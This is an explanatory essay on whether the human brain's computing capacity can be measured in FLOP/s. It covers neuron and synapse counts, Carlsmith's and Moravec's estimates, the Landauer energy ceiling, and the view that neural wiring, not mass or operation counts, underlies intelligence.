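# Can the human brain's computing capacity be equated with a computer's, and what does its wiring add beyond mass?

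## What brain mass, wiring and computing power are, and how each is measured

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. It receives signals from the senses, processes and stores information, and controls the body. Computers also process and store information, and people have compared the two on one scale almost since computers were invented. John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first computers, estimated in *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958, that the brain's nerve cells handle about 10¹¹ bits a second. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when available hardware would be "equivalent" to a brain. A common claim today is that some machine has matched or passed the human brain's computing power.

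That claim combines three questions: how much the brain computes, what makes it intelligent, and whether a machine with the same capacity, meaning the same amount of computation per second, would be as intelligent. The brain's intelligence might come from the amount of computing, the way its cells connect, or something else. If a brain performed exactly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a computer that only added random numbers at that rate would match its capacity without being intelligent. Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted that hardware needs the right software and made separate arguments that the software would come, as Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

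### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving signals, mostly on branching extensions called dendrites, and sending them down a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside the cell, so there is a small voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly, which is called a spike.

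The spike travels along the axon to its tips, which meet other cells at junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, changing its voltage. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely.

The strength of a synapse, or its synaptic weight, is how strongly one spike affects the receiving neuron. Strengths change with the past activity of the two neurons, which is one way the brain learns. How finely they vary is unsettled. Among the estimates Carlsmith collects, one is that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable levels, and another is that some synapses may have only two levels. Synapses are also unreliable. At some terminals, a spike releases neurotransmitter less than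 one time in ten.

A brain's wiring is the full set of connections between its neurons, including how strong each connection is. Its firing pattern is which neurons spike and when. The sketch above omits several things, including chemicals that diffuse to many cells at once, direct electrical connections between neurons, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that mostly do maintenance but may do more.

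### Where the brain's numbers come from

Brain mass is easy to measure because a pathologist can put the brain on a scale. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a paper on connecting brains to cloud computing, gives an average of 1,400 grams, though individual adults range from roughly 1,000 to 2,000. The same paper gives the brain's power consumption as 15 to 25 watts, and the commonly quoted 20 watts is the midpoint of that range. Physiologists calculate power consumption from the oxygen and glucose that the brain takes from the blood.

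Counting neurons is harder. For half a century, the accepted figures were 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016, *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*). Azevedo and colleagues (2009), whose paper is the source of the now standard figure of 86 billion neurons, could find no experiment behind the older totals. Researchers had usually counted cells in small samples of thin slices and scaled up the results, which is unreliable because cell density varies so much across the brain.

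To count a brain's cells, researchers cut it into its main parts and grind each part in a detergent that dissolves the cell membranes but not the nuclei, until they have an even soup. They stain all the nuclei with one dye, count those in a few small samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the soup's full volume. A second label sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and multiplying the total by the share of nuclei that carry this label gives the number of neurons. The method assumes, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* states, that no cells were lost during processing and that each cell has exactly one nucleus.

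The 86 billion comes from four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked what four brains can tell us about everyone else's. With a sample mean of 86.1 billion, a standard deviation of 8.1 billion and n = 4, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4,

or about 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study that he found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The women's brains were lighter, but scaling the count up in proportion to mass only brings it to about 79 billion. And among those five women mass was no guide to the count: the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, held 72 billion neurons, and one of 1,386 grams held 62 billion.

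Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, still stands by the usual figure. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), he stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death and recommends using such estimates cautiously. Von Bartheld also replied to Goriely, according to a blog post on the dispute, Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026). He conceded that people vary and that no single number fits every brain, but defended the search for approximate ranges. Goriely seems right about the statistics, but the dispute hardly matters for a comparison with computers, because a range of 60 to 100 billion neurons is narrow next to the other uncertainties.

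Neuron counts for individual regions are even less certain. The usual estimate is that about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the cortex range from 10 to 21 billion.

Synapses are too small to see without an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports a count from five young men. The researchers measured the volume of each region of the neocortex (most of the cortex), counted synapses in small random samples, and multiplied density by volume. The average was 164 trillion. To check whether delayed preservation had affected the count, they left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days under similar conditions and found a drop of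 3.9%, too small to distinguish from chance. Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues (2003) give a rounder figure of 150 trillion in *Aging and the human neocortex*.

A synapse count for the whole brain must also include the other regions, and most writers estimate it by multiplying 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron by about 100 billion neurons, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. If the number per neuron includes both the synapses a neuron makes and those it receives, this method counts every synapse twice, so *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product.

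Tissue removed in surgery provides a check on estimates of the brain's total synapses. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Their software detected about 150 million synapses. It missed 11% of the excitatory ones and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and about 3% of its detections were false. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* gives the fragment some 16,000 neurons, which makes over 9,000 synapses per neuron, near the top of the usual range. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes the sample as a millionth of a brain, so a whole brain at the same density would have 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This only weakly confirms other estimates, because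 much of the brain is white matter, which is mostly fibres and is less dense in synapses than cortex. Estimates for cortex itself also differ. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre, about seven times the density in the surgical sample. A reasonable range for the whole brain is therefore 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, which is too wide to justify quoting the total to two digits.

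The same project shows how wiring is measured. The team cut the tissue into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope, and used software to trace every fibre from slice to slice. The images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). The software sometimes joined fibres from different cells or broke one fibre into pieces, and the neurons that people proofread needed around 760 corrections each. Most connections were weak, but a few pairs of neurons shared up to 50 synapses, which an average per neuron would not reveal. A map of connections at this level is called a connectome. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has had one since 1986, while the human map so far covers only this fragment. Because the slices come from preserved tissue, they show where neurons meet but not when they fire.

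To measure how often neurons fire, researchers have to record from living brains, and they can follow only a limited number of neurons at once. Some human neurons can fire more than 300 times a second, but typical rates are far lower, between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second in most recordings. Even these rates may be too high on average, because older recording methods tend to pick up the active cells. One estimate is that over 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

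The brain's energy supply gives an independent limit on how often neurons can fire, since each spike uses energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that the cortex averages about 0.16. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a tenfold range that rests on indirect evidence. Many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed 10 or even 100.

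### What "computing power" consists of

Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Engineers can calculate a chip's peak rate from its design by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock tick and the ticks per second. They can also time the chip on a test program, which usually gives a lower rate. In 2020, a V100, an Nvidia chip then common in AI work, delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku delivered about 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost roughly $1 billion. The rate also depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but much AI hardware uses 16 or 8 bits,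 which lets the same silicon do more operations per second, so a FLOP/s figure is incomplete without its precision.

Computing power depends not only on arithmetic but also on memory capacity, which is how much data a machine can hold ready for use. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, storing all its synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

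Memory bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the arithmetic units, and on some jobs it holds a chip far below its peak speed. For example, a chip might have a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and memory that delivers 10¹² bytes a second. If a job needs one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte number fetched, the memory supplies 5 × 10¹¹ numbers a second, so the chip performs 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1% of its peak. On a job that used each number a hundred times before fetching the next, the same chip could run at full speed, a hundred times faster.

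When a job is too big for one chip, engineers spread it over many, and the links between them become another limit, because each chip has to wait for results from the others. Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimates for the brain explicitly assume ample memory and communication, and he warns that they don't show which actual computers could do what a brain does. The layout also differs, since most computers keep memory and processor apart and move data between them, while in a brain the synapses that store what it has learned also take part in the processing.

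### Weights, training and running

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of simple units loosely analogous to neurons. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, makes a simple adjustment to the sum, and passes on the result. A large weight means that one unit strongly influences another. Each use of a weight takes about two FLOPs, one to multiply and one to add. Weights are software, so the same chip can be good at quite different things depending on which set it holds.

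Running a network means feeding it an input and computing the output with the weights held fixed. Training finds useful weights. A program runs the network on many examples or attempts, measures how far the results fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly each time. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, trained by playing almost five million games against itself.

Training therefore takes far more computation than running. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. These figures are total operations, whereas FLOP/s measures operations per second. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, classifying the picture takes a ten-thousandth of a second and training takes more than a day. So "enough computing power" for an ability can mean enough to use it or enough to learn it, and the two may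 differ by many orders of magnitude.

People disagree about what a computer would need to match a brain. On the capacity view, some number of operations per second, given suitable software, is enough to do everything the brain does, so brains and machines can be measured on the same scale. On the wiring view, intelligence lies in how neurons connect and fire together, which a count of operations leaves out. On the algorithm view, what matters is the procedure a system carries out, which very different hardware and wiring could implement. On the living-medium view, a brain does what it does partly because it is living tissue, so computation is not a full explanation, and a computer with the same capacity, or even the same wiring diagram, would lack something that the tissue provides.

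## The view that a brain can be matched in operations per second

The strong version of the capacity view is that machines as intelligent as people will arrive soon after hardware matches the brain. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." The weak version, which Carlsmith defends, is only that some number of FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, given the right software. A person can accept the weak version and reject the strong one, since the software might take a very long time to create.

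Carlsmith explains the weak claim with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and has only a steel bridge to learn from. She can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel. If she finds that 100,000 are enough, a better design might still need far fewer. It would make little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith is likewise looking for a sufficient number of FLOP/s, which need not be the smallest possible number or a measure of what the brain itself performs.

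He uses "task" to mean turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a review of average quality within a week. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious. He also assumes that a powerful enough computer can do every such task. Many scientists share this assumption, but some critics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, have argued against it.

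### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system. Engineers have also written vision programs that do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used this overlap to convert nerve tissue into computing power. About a million fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain, and he took each one to signal edges and movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second, so matching it takes

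10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec then scaled up by volume. He put the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An instruction is one elementary step of a program and not exactly a FLOP, so this figure is only loosely comparable with Carlsmith's.

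The second step assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, however their cells are connected. But if abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, as the wiring view holds, two pieces of tissue of the same size could do very different work, and a ratio of volumes can't reveal the difference. Moravec's total is therefore no evidence against the wiring view, because his calculation assumes that wiring doesn't matter.

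In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons rather than by volume and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the total rose tenfold. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on brain emulation, objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure for volume to be a fair basis, and preferred to count neurons. No one had measured how much computing a given volume or neuron does elsewhere in the brain, so neither man could cite such a measurement.

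Carlsmith repeated the scaling with several ratios. He also replaced Moravec's figure for the retina with two newer ones from artificial neural networks trained to predict the spikes of retinal cells.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10⁹ | Whole brain, from the newer 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
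| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The totals range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second, and most of that spread comes from the retina, which was supposed to be well understood. Moravec's 10⁹ covers only detecting edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light.

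Still, those extra functions would need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and movement to explain the newer figures, which Carlsmith finds surprising. One likely reason for the gap is that the networks reproduce the spikes of individual cells, a harder task than finding edges, which is all Moravec asked for. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and some image-recognition programs process larger images at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the high totals as weak evidence that a brain needs more computation than his other methods indicate.

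Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second also depends on good software. It works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He imagined very efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time without copying any of them.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one thirtieth efficiency. If so, the closeness of their match supports the estimate.

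This is a poor check because nobody has measured that efficiency, so very different estimates for the brain could have seemed to pass. An estimate of 10¹³ would have implied an efficiency of a third, which might have sounded right for perhaps the best player in history, while 10¹⁶ would have implied about one in 3,000, which might have sounded right for a game that no brain evolved to play.

### Scaling up from the visual cortex

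The same approach works to some extent for the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

To get from there to a whole brain, Carlsmith needed to know how much of the visual cortex does this kind of sorting, and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since it copes badly with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. He had to guess both. His middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a network 100 times as costly:

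10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

or 10¹⁶ with the smaller share. Other guesses take the range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up" and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That seems right. The visual cortex also takes part in prediction, learning and even movement, so there may be no definite share of it that sorts pictures.

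### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that starts from cells instead of tasks. A chemical process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. So a program that turned each cell's incoming signals into the right outgoing ones could leave out most of what happens inside the cell.

The main thing to count is how often a spike arrives at a synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second, the number of arrivals per second lies between

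10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 = 10¹⁵.

In the simplest model, simulating a spike's arrival at a synapse takes one FLOP. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage when one does. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for this, since synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths.

One FLOP may be too little, because the channels at a synapse take time to open and close. The voltage rises and fades over several milliseconds, and its shape can determine whether two incoming spikes add up to trigger a new one. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, budgeted 40 FLOPs per spike for this effect. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to leave room for other complications, so the total is

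10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A working model would also have to calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, updated every 10 milliseconds, requires about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many kinds of firing needs about 10,000. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the channels in the membrane and updates every tenth of a millisecond, needs about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the totals are about 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s respectively.

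The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. In the simplest proposals, each change in a synapse's strength takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. The usual method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some mathematical methods take vastly more, but Carlsmith found nobody who thinks the brain uses them. Many of the changes involved in learning are also slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses disappeared and formed in two weeks.

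He adds nothing for glia, diffusing chemicals and the brain's other signals. These may well matter, but most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, and most researchers who model the brain treat them as secondary. He concedes that researchers may do so only because spikes are easier to measure.

The calculations for synapses, firing and learning aren't independent, so it is less reassuring than it looks that all three fit within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and noticed that 10 to 100 times as much would cover many of the other models. He calls his choices of low and high values "neither principled nor fully independent".

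The range could be too low. Carlsmith counts no operations for a synapse when no spike arrives, but some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not one does. That takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. A neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues built in 2020 to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate for every neuron, the whole brain would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

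The estimate could also be too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the method to a computer chip, the V100. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this figure would be 200,000 times too high, because many transistors work together on each operation.

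Neurons may do the same. By one estimate, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more persuasive than those for a higher one. But the chip example also supports the wiring view, because counting parts gives the right answer only if you already know how the parts work together.

Firing rates account for much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and earlier writers. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, a rate at least 200 times Carlsmith's, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he started from about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each to cover interactions in the dendrites. That gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating a brain closely enough to capture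 someone's personality. Published totals of all kinds range from 10¹² to 10²⁸, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

### The ceiling from energy

Physics offers a rough upper limit. To erase a bit is to put it in a fixed state, so that nothing shows any longer whether it was 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the computer's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics then requires entropy to rise somewhere else, in practice as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit must release at least

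k × T × ln 2 joules,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At the brain's temperature of about 310 K, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second,

or roughly 10²².

An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A computer running on the brain's power at the brain's temperature could therefore perform at most about 10²¹ of these operations per second.

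This would cap what the brain does if the brain worked by ordinary FLOPs, but it might not. A machine can in principle avoid erasing anything by computing in steps it can undo. For example, if it keeps one of the two numbers it multiplies, it can recover the other from the product. If a brain worked like that, it could do a lot of computing per erased bit, and matching it might take more than 10²² FLOP/s.

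Carlsmith thinks this unlikely because the brain is nowhere near that efficient. A single spike releases more than ten billion times the energy that Landauer's limit requires for erasing one bit. Reversible computers would need far more precise components than engineers have now, while the brain is warm and noisy and relies on molecules drifting across gaps between neurons.

He also reports an argument based on ATP, the molecule that fuels the brain. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the upper limit below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

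As Carlsmith points out, these arguments hardly use Landauer's principle. They rely on expert judgement about how efficient cells are. Landauer's limit depends only on power and temperature, so a 20-watt heating pad at body temperature has the same limit as a brain.

### What Carlsmith concludes

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence. He trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, and suspects that his way of finding experts favoured people who expect low numbers. His estimate is rough but still useful, and he is unusually open about how he reached it.

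Ten V100 chips can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but they could not necessarily replace a brain. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synaptic strengths would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, far more than ten V100s can hold. Carlsmith's (2020) estimate of the brain's computing power sets aside both memory and software. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he says that even if his best guesses are right, AI systems as capable as the brain are not necessarily close, because creating and training them is a substantial further challenge.

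### Why software might follow hardware

Moravec thought he had an answer to the software problem, and he made forecasts with dates. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs 10¹² operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough machine in about ten years. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million and again thought it could be closed in ten years.

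By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to pay for such a project, so he estimated when the hardware would become cheap. He predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he forecast that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030. He focused on cheap machines because he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do.

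Moravec expected the software to take longer. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water and chess was going under. The peaks were movement, hand–eye coordination and social interaction, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century, by about 2048. "Soon after" therefore meant something like twenty years.

His main evidence was the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions a second, and progress was slow. Then their computing power began to double every year, and programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

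Moravec thought chess was an exception that supported the pattern. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and over forty years the programs went from terrible to world champion. He credited the improvement to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

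He also expected hardware to do part of the programmers' work. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text ran at about 10 million instructions a second, and people had to design the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 million instructions a second, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. A large computer could do the learning once, and engineers could then copy the result to any number of smaller machines.

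Many of Moravec's colleagues disagreed. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had the stronger argument about vision, because a program could follow a white line with a million instructions a second but needed about a hundred times as many to follow a road.

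Moravec's examples show that too little hardware can hold software back. They can't establish that enough hardware leads people to develop the software, because he picked fields in which somebody had found a workable method. He was more careful in a reply to the economist Robin Hanson than in his book, and called computing power the pacing factor only "under current circumstances".

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also combined a brain estimate with hardware trends, and argued that AI would surpass people within the first third of the 21st century. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming that neurons signal 100 times a second.

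Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. One of his examples is a set of programs by Lloyd Watts's group that do the job of several regions of the brain's hearing system. Kurzweil also used a sound-locating program by Watts to estimate the brain's capacity. The program needs 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the regions it replaces make up about 0.1% of the brain, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain.

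Moravec envisioned software coming from learning programs run on faster machines. Watts's programs suggest another source, in which engineers work out what each region of the brain does and write a program that does the same. If software comes that way, its arrival depends mainly on how quickly neuroscientists come to understand those regions, and faster chips will not help much until they do.

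## The view that intelligence lies in how neurons are connected and fire

The case for the wiring view, and against judging brains and machines by capacity, has four steps:

1. Two brains can be equal in mass, number of neurons and average firing rate, and still differ in what they can do.
2. Learning changes a brain's connections far more than it changes its mass.
3. So mass and capacity don't determine how intelligent a brain is.
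4. So hardware alone doesn't determine how intelligent a machine is.

The scientists best known for this view were each trying to explain something narrower, such as how the brain stores a memory or how a newborn animal can already do so much. They didn't argue for the view in exactly this form.

### Hebb on neurons that fire together

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb gave the view its best-known early form in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He started from a rule for how synapses change. As *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes it, if cell A repeatedly helps fire cell B, some change in one or both cells makes A better at firing B. People often shorten this to "cells that fire together, wire together".

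Suppose the sight of a triangle makes a certain group of neurons fire. Each time, the connections among them get stronger. Eventually the neurons form what Hebb called a cell assembly, a group joined in closed loops, so activity keeps circulating after the triangle is gone. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* (Brown, 2026) shows from Hebb's unpublished notes that he took the loops from the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó. An assembly can also fire when there is no triangle in view, so Hebb thought assemblies could be the basis of thought. A chain of them, each setting off the next, would be a train of thought.

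In notes from 1945, quoted in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020), Hebb wrote that two perceptions differ in the "mode of combination of cells" and don't need totally different sets of cells. A comparison based on counting can miss this difference. If five out of ten neurons fire at a given moment, there are 252 possible patterns, and someone who only counts spikes can't tell them apart because they all have the same number.

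Karl Lashley, who had supervised Hebb's doctorate, had written that it wasn't clear that the synapse was important for learning at all. Hebb asked him to be a co-author, but Lashley declined and, by Hebb's account, called the theory worthless because it was so vague. Ten years after the book came out, Hebb also criticised it for vagueness and conceded that cell assemblies were hard to test. The theory also lacked inhibition, so there was no ready way to switch an assembly off. Hebb later suggested that inhibitory circuits do this once an assembly has helped to fire the next one.

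Later evidence supports the rule about synapses better than it supports the theory of thought. *An investigation of Hebbian phase sequences as assembly graphs* reports that when stimulation makes neurons fire within milliseconds of each other, the synapses strengthen and new branches grow over the following minutes to hours. But it also describes a remaining gap between synchronised firing and the perception of anything complex.

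### Seung and Lichtman on the connectome

Sebastian Seung, a physicist who became a neuroscientist, claimed, "I am my connectome." Zuckerman (2010), in *tedglobal sebastian seung mapping the connectome*, reports that Seung thought memories, and possibly personality and intellect, might be stored in the connections between a person's neurons. Seung said that nobody had the technology to test this.

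Seung distinguishes two selves in a passage of his book that The Marginalian (2012) reprints. One changes from moment to moment with the brain's activity, while the other keeps a person's memories and character, even through sleep, and changes slowly, as the connectome does. He says in Scientific American's interview *The Age of Connectome* that a smoker who puts down a cigarette has changed her neural activity, but one who gives up for life has probably changed her connectome. Wiring and firing therefore belong to the same view, since the connections shape which firing patterns can occur, and those patterns gradually change the connections by Hebb's rule.

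Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist who maps wiring with electron microscopes, also advocates complete maps. *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome*, a 2009 paper from his group, explains why average connection rates might not be enough to describe a circuit. Researchers often describe a circuit by how likely one type of neuron is to connect to another, which treats each neuron's connections as independent of its neighbours'. Yet neurons often connect to a nonrandom selection of the cells within reach, and during development they compete for the same targets. Two circuits could therefore have the same averages but be wired quite differently.

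A map of the brain's wiring might still explain very little. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* criticizes a proposal to map every synapse in a mouse brain for carefully calculating the amount of work but showing no apparent need for new concepts. This is a fair objection to expecting a map to explain the mind by itself, but abilities could depend on wiring even if nobody could interpret the map.

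### Equal parts, different abilities

The same artificial neuron can compute different things depending on the strength of its connections. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. A unit like this might have two inputs and fire when its total input reaches 2. If both connections have strength 1, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". If both have strength 2, it fires when at least one input is on, so it computes "or". The unit does the same number of operations in both cases.

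This is harder to show for whole brains, because nobody has found two with the same mass, number of neurons and firing rate and then compared their abilities. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a cow is no smarter than a mouse even though its brain is over 100 times the size, but a cow also has a far larger body to run.

Suppose a brain kept all its neurons and synapses, with their strengths, but the neuron each synapse leads to were chosen at random. Signals from the eyes would scatter all over the brain, and the neurons that control breathing would no longer drive the right muscles. The person would lose every ability and die. But if the neurons still fired as often as before, Carlsmith's method of counting spikes at synapses would give the same estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

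Random rewiring would change the brain's mass, though, because most connections in a brain are short, and joining neurons at random across the whole organ would take far more fibre. It might also change the firing rates, since random connections could make activity die out or run out of control. One can assume for the sake of argument that neither happens, or imagine a milder shuffle in which only neurons close to each other swap targets.

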